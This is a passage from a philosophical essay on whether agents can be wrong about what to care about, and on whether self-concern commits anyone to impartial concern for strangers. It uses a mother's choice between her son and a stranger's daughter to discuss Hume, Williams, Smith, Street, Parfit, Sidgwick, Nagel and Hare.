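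Finally, our actions can change the population and what it wants. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, and warns that people might otherwise have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to make the total more favourable to themselves. A government that didn't want to pay for schools could persuade parents that education is useless. If we judged it by the preferences people ended up with, it would have done as well as a government that built the schools. We could prevent this by using only the present preferences of people alive today, but then people born later would count only to the extent that people alive today care about them.

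## Whether an agent can be wrong about what to care about

The mother raised the weight she gave the stranger's daughter because she already suspected that 0.1 was too little. Suppose another mother in the same position understands every argument so far and still keeps the weight at 0.1. Her preferences are coherent, and she knows how much the girl would gain from the summer school. If we tell her that she ought to give the girl more weight, she can reply that she doesn't want to, and ask what could make it true that she ought to.

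### From "is" to "ought"

Two claims in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, make her question hard to answer. The first is that writers on morality move, without explanation, from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. For example, an argument might start from the premises that the girl would gain 6 units of welfare and the mother would lose 1, and conclude that the mother ought to pay. The mother can accept both figures and reject the conclusion without contradicting herself. We could add the premise that people ought to help whenever others would gain more than they themselves would lose, but that premise already contains an "ought", and she can reject it too.

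The gap is equally a problem for someone who defends her. "She gives the girl a weight of 0.1" is also a statement about what is the case, so it doesn't follow that 0.1 is the right weight, or even that she ought to act on it. Anyone who thinks people ought to do whatever best satisfies their own preferences needs a further premise, just as a utilitarian does.

Hume also thought that reason discovers what is true or false, and that a desire can't be false because it doesn't represent the world as being any particular way. It is therefore not contrary to reason, he wrote, to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He said the same of choosing one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease, so his view doesn't favour selfishness. By his standard, a person makes no error whether they multiply strangers' welfare by zero or by a million.

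He allowed that a desire can be mistaken, but only in the sense that it depends on a mistaken belief. If I want a fruit because I believe it is delicious, and you convince me that it isn't, I will stop wanting it.

Many philosophers still hold a view like Hume's. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell calls a view "subjectivist" if it bases a person's reasons on her desires, and notes that on the simplest versions nobody can rationally assess the desires themselves. A subjectivist can tell the mother that she has chosen the wrong means, but has to accept her ultimate aims.

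### Gin, petrol and internal reasons

In *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. It would still be rational for him to drink it, given what he believes. Parfit (2001) draws the same distinction in *Rationality and Reasons*, where he says that facts provide reasons, while rationality depends on beliefs.

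According to Williams, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from the motivations she already has to a motivation to do it. He called such reasons internal. Her motivations include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as desires. When she deliberates, she might look up facts and find means to her ends, but she might also see how to combine two projects, decide which of two conflicting wishes matters more to her, or imagine something so vividly that she starts or stops wanting it.

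This can change what the mother ought to do, even if her weights stay the same. As before, sending her son scores 3 and sending the girl scores −0.4. If the mother has misunderstood the girl's situation and the place would be worth 60 units to the girl, sending the girl scores −1 + 6, or 5. The mother then has a reason to send the girl, just as the man has a reason to leave the bottle alone.

Deliberation can also change the weights. Suppose the mother pictures the girl's summer properly for the first time and finds that she cares about the girl half as much as about her own son. If the girl would gain 6 units, sending her now scores 2, still less than the 3 for sending the son. The mother would prefer to send the girl only if the girl's weight exceeded two thirds. But if the son didn't want the place, the mother would pay for the girl at a weight of 0.5 and keep her money at 0.1.

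All of this depends on the mother having some motivation to start from. Williams discusses a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call the man selfish or brutal and wish he were different. But if nothing in his existing attitudes could lead him to treat her better, Williams denies that the man has a reason to.

Williams argued that a reason must be able to explain why a person acts. If the man has no motivation connected with his wife's happiness, her unhappiness can't explain his being kind to her. He might come to believe that her unhappiness gives him a reason to be kind, and this belief might move him. But Williams doubted that anyone could say what the man would then believe, other than that deliberation from his existing motivations would lead him to be kind.

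A critic can accept that reasons must be able to move people, but add that they need only move people who are fully rational. Perhaps a fully rational man would be moved by his wife's unhappiness whatever he wanted beforehand. Williams's argument doesn't rule this out, because he assumes that rational deliberation always begins from what a person already cares about.

### Whether fully rational people would agree

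On the account the philosopher Michael Smith gives in *The Moral Problem* (1994), the mother has reason to do whatever she would want herself to do in her actual situation if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes fitting her desires into a coherent, unified whole.

So far, this could give different people different reasons. Smith also claims that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. He counts tastes as part of the circumstances, so Ann and Bob could still like different fruit. If fully rational, they would agree that someone with Ann's tastes should get the banana and someone with Bob's the strawberry. If Smith is right, the mother can be wrong about the girl even if nothing she now wants would lead her to change her mind, because every fully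 rational person would give the same answer.

Smith pointed out that we argue about reasons as if there were one right answer, and that moral argument has sometimes produced agreement, as it did about slavery. In Clearer Thinking's *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian (with Tyler John)* (2025), the philosopher Tyler John gives a related argument for utilitarianism. Bentham and his successors wanted to abolish slavery, give women the vote and decriminalise homosexuality long before most people did. John says some see this as powerful evidence for utilitarianism, much as we admire a scientific theory whose predictions come true.

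The comparison with science is weaker than it looks. An astronomer's prediction succeeds if the comet appears, and people can check that without accepting the astronomer's theory. Utilitarians predicted what people would later believe about slavery and voting, and we count the change as moral progress because we now share those beliefs. This history may still be evidence that people tend to agree when they argue for long enough. But it covers only humans, many of them in societies that influenced one another, so it is weak evidence about every possible rational agent.

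Making one's desires coherent doesn't seem to produce convergence either. The parent with inconsistent judgements could make them consistent in ways that give the stranger quite different weights. Smith can answer that a unified set of desires needs general principles, which some of these ways will fit better than others. But "parents should put their own children first" is a general principle too. Fully rational people might all want Ann to favour Ann's child and Bob to favour Bob's. Even if fully rational people did converge, the mother would learn only that the girl has a correct weight, which might be 0.1.

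Smith also accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of the sort we argue about, so even one coherent and fully informed dissenter would be a problem for his account.

### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard described such a dissenter. His Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, is ideally coherent and aims to make other people suffer. The axioms allow us to represent him by giving everyone else's welfare a weight of −1. Better information won't improve him, because if he learns exactly how each torture feels to the victim, he will use that knowledge to choose a worse one.

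Smith has to say either that this Caligula is impossible or that he is irrational in some way that isn't inconsistency or ignorance. Sharon Street, who follows Hume on this point, holds that people have a reason to do something if their judgement that they have that reason survives scrutiny by the standards set by their other judgements about reasons. When Caligula examines his wish to torture people, he finds nothing in his outlook that counts against it. Street therefore thinks that he has conclusive reasons to torture people for fun, and that he isn't making a mistake.

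On Street's view, most of us still have excellent reasons, by our own standards, to lock up a consistent torturer, because we care about his victims. The view also doesn't excuse actual torturers, who are seldom so consistent. A real torturer probably loves somebody and resents being hurt himself, and we could argue against his cruelty from either attitude.

Realists, who believe that some truths about reasons don't depend on what anyone wants, think the example of Caligula refutes Street's view. They argue that if her view were correct, he would have conclusive reasons to torture people, and that he has no such reasons. Street agrees that her view has this implication, but she accepts that he has those reasons. The choice between the two sides depends on whether we are more confident that Caligula has no reason to torture people or that reasons must come from an agent's own point of view.

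Most people would be more confident about the torture. But "Caligula has no reason to do this" can mean both that nobody should be tortured and that Caligula has overlooked something. Street can say the first as firmly as anyone, speaking from her own values. As for the second, Caligula already knows every fact about pain that a doctor or a victim could tell him, so the realist must mean that he has overlooked a further fact, that the pain an act causes is a reason not to do it.

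Street has argued elsewhere that realists can't easily explain how we would know such facts. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors leave surviving children, whether or not those attitudes were correct. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the two to match. Realists often answer that some moral truths are evident to anyone who thinks about them clearly. In a comment on an essay about effective altruism by Greenberg and Ace, one utilitarian says this about the claim that no individual's good matters more than another's, comparing it to our knowledge that nothing can be red and green all over at once. Another commenter asks how this makes his belief any truer than Catholic dogma.

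The comparison with colours is less persuasive because thoughtful people don't disagree about colours the way they do about the utilitarian's claim. Achmiz, for example, has evidently considered that claim and doesn't find it self-evident. The claim that Caligula ought not to torture people is much less controversial, so a realist can defend it more easily than equal weights.

### Agony and future Tuesdays

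Derek Parfit, probably the best-known recent critic of subjectivism, thought a person could be wrong even about whether to care about his own pain. In *On What Matters*, he imagines knowing that some future event would put him in agony. Suppose he has all the facts and deliberates as well as possible, but still has no desire to avoid this agony, which wouldn't interfere with anything else he wants. A subjectivist has to say that Parfit has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thought he obviously does, because of what agony is like, and concluded that subjectivism is false.

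A subjectivist can answer that pain is agony partly because the person in it desperately wants it to stop. Parfit lacks this desire now but will have it when the agony comes, and that can give him a reason to act now. This answer works only if future desires give people reasons before they have those desires. Someone who accepts that claim no longer holds that all our reasons depend on our present motivations, and may have to explain why people who don't now care about their future desires should take them into account.

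Parfit's most famous example of a mistaken preference is Future Tuesday Indifference, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. We can describe him with a coherent utility function. If mild pain counts as −1 and agony as −100, and he multiplies the score for any future Tuesday by zero, agony on Tuesday scores 0 and mild pain on Monday scores −1.

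In an interview, Parfit (1995) explained why he thought this attitude irrational. The agony will be much worse, which is a reason not to prefer it, and its happening on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He compared the attitude to the common bias towards the near future, which he thought less obviously arbitrary.

Street replied with *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street offers two ways to understand the man. In one, his attitude changes at midnight. When Tuesday comes, he hates the pain as much as anybody would and tries to escape the operation he arranged on Sunday. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, almost as if a new person took over his body every Tuesday. The question becomes partly a moral one about whether the earlier self may impose pain on the later one.

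On the other reading, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street asks us to imagine this in detail. Such a man might be as calm as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He isn't suffering in the usual way, so it no longer seems irrational for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Street has changed the example. Street's man, Indy, goes through a regular psychological cycle that happens to coincide with Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out what day it was. He really prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, which is sensible.

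To isolate the effect of the day, Chappell offers Indy a choice. We can wait until Tuesday and use a machine to give him the full experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday, or we can wait until Wednesday and cause him only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he will suffer much more just because it falls on a Tuesday, and he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

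This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make the man look reasonable. She can still hold that a man who really chose Tuesday, and whose other judgements all supported the choice, would be strange but not mistaken. Chappell's case makes that harder to believe but doesn't show that it is inconsistent.

Parfit gave a similar example about concern for other people. A man with Within-a-Mile Altruism gives generously to the victims of a fire less than a mile away, but cares little about victims a mile and a quarter away. His altruism seems arbitrary in the same way as indifference to Tuesdays, because the extra distance doesn't reduce the victims' suffering.

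A utilitarian would like to say the same about the mother, since the girl's summer is just as real even though she is someone else's daughter. The mother can agree that distances and days of the week are irrelevant and still deny that being her son is as arbitrary as being within a mile of her house. The examples suggest that people can be wrong to care about arbitrary differences, but whether hers is arbitrary depends on the earlier question of whether relationships justify unequal weights.

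### What "should" could mean

These disagreements affect the meaning of the sentence "The mother should give the stranger's daughter more weight."

| Account | What the speaker is doing | Whether the speaker is right about the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Stating a truth about her reasons that doesn't depend on what anyone wants | Depends on what reasons there are |
| Her own idealised desires (Williams, Street) | Saying where her existing attitudes would lead her after good deliberation | Depends on her other attitudes |
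| Everyone's idealised desires (Smith) | Saying what all fully rational people would want done in her place | Depends on whether they would converge, and on what |
| Expressivist | Expressing a plan or attitude about what to do in her place | Each of us answers with an attitude of our own |

On the realist account, the mother may be mistaken no matter how long she deliberates, and people usually mean this kind of mistake when they accuse someone of caring too little. But realism doesn't specify the right weight, so Achmiz could be a realist and believe that the truths about reasons favour his mother. Accepting realism can still change which moral theory someone finds convincing. In the Clearer Thinking episode, John says that Singer used to be a preference utilitarian, and that arguments for moral realism helped persuade him to count happiness instead.

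If "should" refers to the mother's own idealised desires, whether she should care more about the girl depends on facts about the mother. Suppose she was angry last year when a richer family ignored her son's needs. If she still thinks they were wrong, and can find no relevant difference between their case and hers, good deliberation may lead her to raise the girl's weight. Another mother, who thought the richer family had done nothing wrong, might have no such reason, and then it would be false that she should care more. The answer could therefore differ for two women who treat the girl in exactly the same way.

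Expressivists think that a sentence about what an agent ought to care about doesn't describe a fact. Hare, who thought that equal concern for people requires utilitarianism, held a view of this kind about what matters. Daily Philosophy's *Nothing Matters. Or Does It?* tells how he talked a Swiss student out of the belief that nothing matters. Hare argued that when we say something matters, we express concern for it, and concern is always somebody's. The student was concerned about many things, so things did matter to him.

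Daily Philosophy concludes that when we say something like "the girl matters", we are only saying something about ourselves. Most expressivists would object to that wording. If "the girl matters" meant "I am concerned about the girl", a teacher who said it and the mother who denied it could both be right, and they wouldn't be disagreeing. Expressing an attitude is more like calling out "Build the pool!" when somebody else calls out "Build the theatre!" Neither person is describing their own mind, but they do disagree, because a town that can afford only one can't do what both of them want.

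Gibbard's version treats a judgement about what someone ought to do as a plan for what to do in that person's situation. I can plan for being the mother, with all her feelings, and my plan may be to send the girl. I can also plan for being Caligula, with his desires, and decide to leave people alone. An expressivist can therefore say that Caligula ought not to torture anyone, whatever his desires are. Street can't say this about his reasons as she understands them.

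It is less clear what being wrong means on this account. Kurth, in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, discusses Gibbard's claim that his theory leaves room for one type of innocent mistake. I might, for example, think your plan made sense given the advice you had and still reject it. If I reject the mother's plan, she is mistaken from my point of view and I am mistaken from hers. Expressivists can add that either of us may reject our present plan after thinking harder, but they don't believe any further fact settles which of us is right if we keep disagreeing.

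Parfit thought that this conceded everything important. In *On what matters* (2011), he writes that normativity is "either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts", and he places expressivism close to nihilism. According to The New York Review of Books, he believed that without objective reasons nothing could truly matter, however much we cared about it. Hare would have answered that all the student wanted was for things to matter to people. If Parfit was right about what we mean by "matters", but there are no irreducibly normative facts, then the philosopher J. L. Mackie was right that when we say people ought to care about strangers, we are trying to state an objective truth and failing.

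### Caring about total welfare without objective moral truth

Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, has noticed many effective altruists who, unlike Parfit, deny that there is any objective moral truth, but still say that everyone should maximise total happiness minus suffering. In a Twitter poll he ran, more than half of the effective altruists who answered said that they weren't moral realists, though people who answer a Twitter poll may not be typical.

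Greenberg and Ace consider two things such a person might mean by "only utility is valuable". One is a description of what the person cares about, which Greenberg and Ace think is almost certainly false. They ask whether you would let someone you love suffer terribly for a 1 per cent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. On average, this would spare 1.01 strangers, so anyone who cared only about total utility would accept. To accept, you would need to give each stranger more than 99 per cent of the weight you give to the person you love. Greenberg and Ace admit they can't prove nobody is like this.

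The person might instead mean that she cares about many things but should put total welfare ahead of the rest. This makes sense if there are objective moral obligations. Greenberg and Ace ask what "should" means if there aren't, and find the answers they have heard weak. They think it is usually incoherent to deny objective moral obligations and still believe that one should put total welfare first. They also think it can be harmful, because they have seen people burn out trying to suppress their concern for themselves and their families.

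Tyler John commented that philosophers had already offered several answers. One is that a "should" can express or depend on people's attitudes, as expressivists and constructivists such as Street think. Another is that a person can value something without endorsing the way she values it. Singer, for example, may care more about his family than he wants to. If so, he is describing a conflict within his own values when he says "I should give more." Greenberg replied that he was writing about what effective altruists believe, and that few of those he had spoken to used these answers.

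This complaint about those people seems fair, because someone who tells others how to spend their money should have some idea of what "should" means. But the charge of incoherence is too strong, since an expressivist can reject objective moral truth and still sincerely say that everyone should maximise welfare. On Street's account, the same sentence could be true of anyone whose own values supported it, but probably not of everyone.

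Some effective altruists, like the "amoral" one we met at the start, can also reply that they just care about total welfare. They don't need an objective truth to justify their concern for everyone, any more than an egoist needs one to justify looking after himself. Greenberg and Ace would have little objection, because they recommend that people work out what they intrinsically value and pursue it. They expect that most effective altruists who did this would still spend much of their time helping others.

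He can't also say that the mother is mistaken unless he adds one of the accounts of "should". *Egoism In Disguise*, an essay posted on LessWrong, accepts this consequence. It argues that moral rules are preferences that bind nobody else, so anyone who wants other people to follow a rule has to convince or coerce them. Its writer calls this egoism, although he wants human beings in general to flourish. A commenter, citing de Blanc, objected that this isn't egoism.

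The writer hopes that people who gave up moral judgement would punish one another less, because "nobody deserves to suffer". But if moral claims only report preferences, then so does this one, and it gives somebody who enjoys punishing people no reason to stop. The effective altruist has the same problem with the mother. He can show her photographs of the girl, offer to pay half the fee, or point out anything in her own values that favours the girl. If none of this works, he has to accept that she wants something different.

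He also has one less argument against his own competing wishes. If he loves his sister more than a stranger, that love is one of the things he cares about, so he can't dismiss it as a moral error. He can still say that he endorses his concern for everyone and regrets his partiality, as Singer might. But if he endorses both, the "should" that was supposed to put total welfare first has no more authority than his love for his sister.

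Another commenter on the essay worried about people who find their moral concerns burdensome. Someone who sees her concern for animals as just another preference might train herself not to mind their suffering so that she can eat meat comfortably. Strong concern for others offers some protection against this, because a person who cares a great deal about animals can foresee that they will be worse off if she stops caring.

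The weaker an agent's concern for others, the less reason it gives her to keep it. Suppose the mother's concern for strangers leads her to do things that give them 20 units of welfare and cost her 1, and that worrying about them costs her another 2. If she gives their welfare a weight of 0.5, her concern is worth 10 − 3 = 7 by her own standards, and she will want to keep it. If she gives it a weight of 0.1, her concern is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and she would do better to stop caring about strangers. A realist who thinks that strangers' needs give her reasons can tell her that she would no longer recognize those reasons, while the effective altruist can tell her only that he hopes she won't stop caring.

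## Arguments that concern for oneself leads to concern for everyone

If the mother's concern for herself already committed her to caring about strangers, the effective altruist could argue from that concern instead of only hoping she comes to care about them. Almost everybody cares about their own happiness, so an argument that starts there might persuade even people who have no sympathy for others.

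Philosophers have offered several such arguments, and their conclusions differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that the mother must have some concern for strangers, which her weight of 0.1 already satisfies. A stronger conclusion is that she must care about everyone equally, but she would still have to decide how to combine people's interests. If she can give one person 11 units of welfare and another nothing, or give both 5, she can choose the equal division without favouring anybody, as many of Andreoni and Miller's students did. She has to choose the 11 only if an argument also establishes summation, the requirement to rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare.

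### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick begins with prudence. A prudent person cares as much about her happiness next year as about her happiness today, unless one is more certain than the other. Her good on the whole consists of her good at every time in her life. Sidgwick thinks we form the idea of universal good in the same way, by combining the good of every being that can feel. His argument has four steps.

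1. Each person's good is a part of universal good.
2. From the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come of it.
3. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, and not merely at one part of it.
4. So each of us ought to regard other people's good as much as our own, unless theirs is smaller or we are less able to know or achieve it.

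The mother can accept step 2 but reject step 3. She may agree that the girl's 6 units rank above her son's 4 from the point of view of the universe, but ask why she should adopt that point of view.

Sidgwick concedes that an egoist can escape the argument in much the same way. If the egoist says that nature designed him to seek his own happiness, he is making a claim about what is good in general. We can then answer that his happiness is no larger a part of the general good than anyone else's equal happiness. But if he says only that he ought to seek his own happiness, Sidgwick sees no way to reason him into utilitarianism. A utilitarian can only try to persuade him that helping others will make him happier.

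Sidgwick also appeals to common sense, which he thinks would lead an ordinary person to say without hesitation that it is wrong to seek one's own happiness by sacrificing someone else's greater happiness, if nobody else gains. Perhaps so, but a person who refuses to put himself first can still put his friends before strangers. In the universalism survey, people on average favoured whoever was closer to them, even when asked to do what was morally right. Sidgwick, like Frank Jackson, explains such favouritism by saying that looking after a few people close to us usually does the most good, but this doesn't explain the mother's choice, where the girl would gain more.

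If all four steps hold, the argument establishes equal concern. It also comes close to establishing summation, because Sidgwick treats universal good as a quantity made of parts. Someone who would rather two people get 5 units each than one get 11 and the other nothing can object at step 1 that the goodness of the whole depends on how the parts are distributed. Sidgwick also admits that people who already believe in other moral axioms, such as one about keeping promises, can take the argument as showing only that benevolence is another axiom and still deny that it overrides the rest.

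### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick took the egoist's escape seriously. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". Each person is concerned with the quality of their own life in a way that they are not concerned with the quality of other people's lives, and he could not see how to prove that this difference is irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at. He accepted the principle of benevolence as self-evident, but he also thought it irrational for a person to sacrifice their own happiness to any other end. Skorupski notes in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that Sidgwick examined three methods of ethics and found only these two, egoism and impartiality, grounded in practical reason.

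The two principles conflict whenever helping others would make a person less happy overall. The mother loses 1 unit of happiness by paying for the girl, so she should keep the money according to prudence but send the girl according to benevolence. If God rewarded people for doing their duty, paying would be in her interest. But Sidgwick had no intuition that anyone would reward her, and he didn't think wanting it to be true was much evidence.

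Without such a guarantee, he thought, practical reason would be "divided against itself" in these cases, and the stronger of her non-rational impulses would decide. He did not conclude that people should give up morality, but he thought we would have to stop trying to make it completely rational. Duty and self-interest agree in most ordinary situations, and sympathy and upbringing would still lead people to want everyone to follow rules that promote general happiness.

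Coherence wouldn't settle the conflict for her. She could consistently weight her own welfare three times as heavily as anyone else's, but she would have no principle for deciding whether three is the right number.

Sidgwick's dualism also leaves out what the mother most wants to do, which is to send her son. Prudence requires her to keep the money, and benevolence requires her to send the girl. To represent her conflict, we need a principle that lets her favour people she loves at her own expense. Shaver (2022) observes in *The Decline of Egoism* that many philosophers who now believe in something like Sidgwick's dualism have replaced the egoist's reasons with agent-relative ones, which can include reasons to favour one's family.

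### Attempts to refute the egoist

G. E. Moore thought Sidgwick had conceded far too much. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he called the view that egoism is rational an "absurd conclusion" and complained that Sidgwick never explained what it means for something to be the ultimate rational end "for himself". Moore then tried to show that egoism contradicts itself. Shaver sets out his argument in four steps.

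1. The egoist says that he ought to maximise his own good, and that other people ought to maximise theirs instead of his.
2. To call something "my good" is to say that it is good that I have it.
3. If it is good that I have something, everyone ought to promote my having it.
4. So the egoist has to say both that other people ought to promote his good and that they ought not to.

If this argument worked, the egoist would have to give other people's good the same importance as his own. But he has two replies. H. A. Prichard pointed out that the egoist can avoid step 2 by talking about happiness instead of good, since "each person ought to seek their own happiness" doesn't imply that anybody's happiness is good. C. D. Broad showed how to reject step 3. An egoist can agree that two equally pleasant experiences are equally good, whoever has them, and still hold that each of us is properly concerned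 only with our own.

The mother can also use Broad's reply and say that each parent is properly concerned above all with their own child. Shaver adds that Prichard thought his relation to his father could justify doing less good overall. Philosophers who believe in such special duties can't accept Moore's argument against egoism without giving up those duties.

According to Shaver, another argument better explains why philosophers stopped taking egoism seriously in the decades after Sidgwick. The philosopher A. C. Ewing, who put it most clearly, argued that even if hurting others always made us less happy, that would not be the main reason it is wrong. He thought that if we can see that our own pleasure is good, we can see just as clearly that it is wrong to hurt someone needlessly and intentionally. On this view, our own happiness can give us reasons, but it is not the only thing that does.

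An egoist can refuse to accept that other people's pain gives him reasons, and Ewing can't use egoism's own premises to force him to. But few people would want to defend that refusal. If Ewing is right, everyone has reason to care to some extent about others. The mother can accept this without changing anything, because it doesn't follow that the girl's welfare gives her as strong a reason as her son's does.

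### Comparing other people with other times

Bertrand Russell, whom Shaver quotes, thought it made no more sense to care only about one's own good than to care on Sundays only about one's welfare on future Sundays. Sidgwick had already noted that if a utilitarian must explain why I should give up my happiness for someone else's, an egoist must explain why I should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. This is especially awkward for those who agree with Hume that the self is only a series of experiences, because they must explain why one experience should be concerned with others in the same series more than with those in another person's.

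Nagel (1970) based his argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* on this comparison, claiming that altruism is a rational requirement on action.

1. My future interests give me reasons to act now, even if I have no present desire to protect them.
2. They do so because the present is only one time among others that are equally real.
3. I am also only one person among others who are equally real.
4. So my interests give everyone a reason to promote them, and other people's interests give me a reason to promote theirs.

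If the mother knows that an untreated tooth will hurt next month, she has a reason to see a dentist today, even if she doesn't care now about that future pain. Nagel thinks another person's toothache can give her a reason just as directly, without her first feeling sympathy. In *Nagel's Internalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper reports that Nagel defines pure altruism as one person's interest directly influencing another's actions because that interest in itself provides a reason to act.

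The partial agent can refuse the move from step 3 to step 4. The mother accepts that the girl is real and that her disappointment would hurt. She can still say that her reason to help her son is agent-relative, and that every parent has a similar reason to help their own child. Piper takes Nagel's thesis to be that when we cite something as a reason, we treat it as having value for anyone similarly situated. On the mother's view, the person similarly situated to her is the girl's mother, whose reason is to help the girl.

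In Nagel's answer, the mother's thought "I ought to help my son" moves her to act. He held that she should be able to make the same judgement from the outside, about herself as merely one of the world's inhabitants, and still be moved by it. He thought this was possible only if her reasons were reasons for everybody. If they lost their force when she saw herself from the outside, she would in effect be treating herself as the only real person, which Nagel called a form of solipsism.

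This argument assumes too much about the outside view. The mother can regard the other woman's decision to put her own daughter first as completely justified without feeling any pull to help. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper says we need to re-examine Nagel's claim that impersonal judgements include accepting a justification for acting. In *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, Thomas reports that Nicholas Sturgeon criticised the argument so decisively in 1974 that Nagel abandoned it, though Thomas tries to defend a revised version.

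Some defenders of impartiality appeal to objectivity instead, saying that our evaluations should be as free from our own standpoint as our beliefs are. Noggle (2003), in *Resisting the Seductive Appeal of Consequentialism*, replies that physics is our best example of a completely objective standpoint, and it contains no values unless there are strange moral facts that few of us believe in. If we stop becoming more objective just before values disappear, we need a reason for stopping there. He suspects that only someone who already favours impartiality would choose that point.

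If Nagel's argument had succeeded, it would have supported equal concern. When an interest gives everyone the same reason, that reason is no stronger for the person whose interest it is. The argument doesn't determine what to do when many people's interests conflict, so someone who accepts it could still prefer to divide things equally.

### Partial in both or neutral in both

Parfit compared times with persons to criticize the self-interest theory, which tells each person to do whatever will make their own life go best as a whole. The theory is neutral between times, because next year's pain counts as much as today's, but partial between persons. A utilitarian can turn his criticism into an argument for impartiality.

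1. "I" and "now" are alike, because each picks out one standpoint among many.
2. So a theory that gives special importance to one and none to the other is unstable. It should be partial in both respects or neutral in both.
3. It is irrational to be partial towards the present.
4. So we should be neutral between persons as well as times.

An obvious reply is to reject step 3. Parfit recognised this and used it to attack the self-interest theory from the other side, since someone can say that our reasons for acting depend on what we care about now. On that view, the mother has a reason to do whatever best satisfies her present preferences, including her preference for her son.

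Being partial in both respects can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the mother gives pain next month a tenth of the weight of pain today, the same discount she applies to a stranger's welfare. Treatment for her tooth would cause 2 units of pain today and prevent 10 next month. She counts the 10 units as only 1, so she stays at home. Next month she will wish that she had gone. But her later self and the stranger have the same complaint, that someone with a different standpoint gave their interests too little weight. If that complaint doesn't show that the mother is irrational about strangers, it is hard to see why it should show that she is irrational about her tooth.

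Most people would rather keep prudence, and can do so by rejecting step 1. As Sidgwick said, the distinction between persons is real and fundamental. The woman who endures the dentist today is the same woman who avoids the pain next month, while a mother who pays for the girl's summer gets none of the girl's 6 units. A utilitarian can answer that this only restates the partial person's belief that it matters who gets the benefit. It does, but the two cases still differ, and the utilitarian's argument works only if they are alike.

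The mother can even apply a single principle to both persons and times and still be partial. She might say that how much we should care about someone depends on our relation to them. She is very closely related to herself next month, through memory, plans and character. She is also closely related to her son, though in a different way, and hardly related to the girl. This would explain why she cares more about her own future and her son's summer than about the girl's. It might also imply that she should care less about herself in 40 years' time, which some people would find hard to accept.

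Comparing other people to other times in one's own life supports at most equal concern for everyone, unless we also add up harms across people the way a prudent person adds them up across times. *Arguments for Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that it would be imprudent to refuse one painful operation now if refusing meant five comparable operations later. It describes utilitarianism as extending to everyone the careful concern that prudent people have for their own interests. If we treat five people as we treat five dates in one life, we will impose one operation on Ann to spare five other people one each. But Ann isn't one of the five people spared, so someone who cares equally about all six can still ask whether their pains should be added as if a single person felt them.

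The same chapter describes a case in which self-interest does favour the greater number. Six people are inside suitcases, one on a footbridge and five on the railway track below. A train will kill the five unless someone topples the suitcase from the bridge, in which case it will kill only the person inside that suitcase. Because somebody has shuffled the suitcases, each person has a one in six chance of surviving if nobody acts and a five in six chance if someone topples the suitcase. All six would want it toppled, even if they cared only about themselves. The chapter uses the case to defend ex ante Pareto. The case resembles the impartial observer's choice, but it doesn't commit selfish people to anything once they learn where they are. If the mother finds out that her son is on the bridge, she no longer has a self-interested or a partial reason to agree to toppling the suitcase.

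### Universal moral judgements

Suppose the mother says that it is right for her to pay for her own son but wrong for the girl's mother to pay for her daughter. Sidgwick would ask her to name a difference between the two cases other than that she and the other woman are different people. He thought it self-evident that there must be such a difference, but he also thought this principle gives incomplete guidance, because it only puts the burden of proof on someone who treats others in a way he would complain about if it were done to him.

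Hare thought that the universal form of moral judgements could do much more. His argument for preference utilitarianism goes roughly like this.

1. If I judge that I ought to do something, I must judge that anyone ought to do it in exactly similar circumstances, including circumstances in which I would be one of the other people affected.
2. To accept a moral judgement sincerely is to want people to act on it in all those cases.
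3. If I fully understand what it is like to be someone else, I will want their preferences satisfied in the case where I am that person, as strongly as they want it now.
4. I should weigh these preferences against one another as I would weigh conflicting preferences of my own.
5. So I ought to do whatever satisfies everyone's preferences most, taking their strength into account.

Suppose the strength of each person's preference matches the welfare at stake. The mother imagines losing the one unit of welfare she loses by paying, then being her son and gaining 4, then being the girl and gaining 6. When she weighs these preferences as if they were all her own, sending her son scores 3 and sending the girl scores 5, so by Hare's method she should send the girl.

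The mother can reject the argument at more than one step. She can accept step 1, because "parents ought to put their own children first" is a universal judgement. At step 3, she can say that understanding how much the girl wants the place is different from coming to want it for her, even in an imaginary case. The coherent Caligula, for example, understands his victims' pain perfectly and wants them to suffer more.

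She can also accept step 3 and refuse step 4. When she imagines being the girl, she may find that she would badly want the place and still believe a mother ought to put her own child first. A runner can likewise badly want to win and believe the judge was right to disqualify her. Hare would count her belief about mothers as one more preference to weigh with the rest. But she doesn't think that wanting her principle to be true makes it true. Like the woman who voted for a swimming pool for the sake of poor children, she can reply that her view is an argument rather than a preference.

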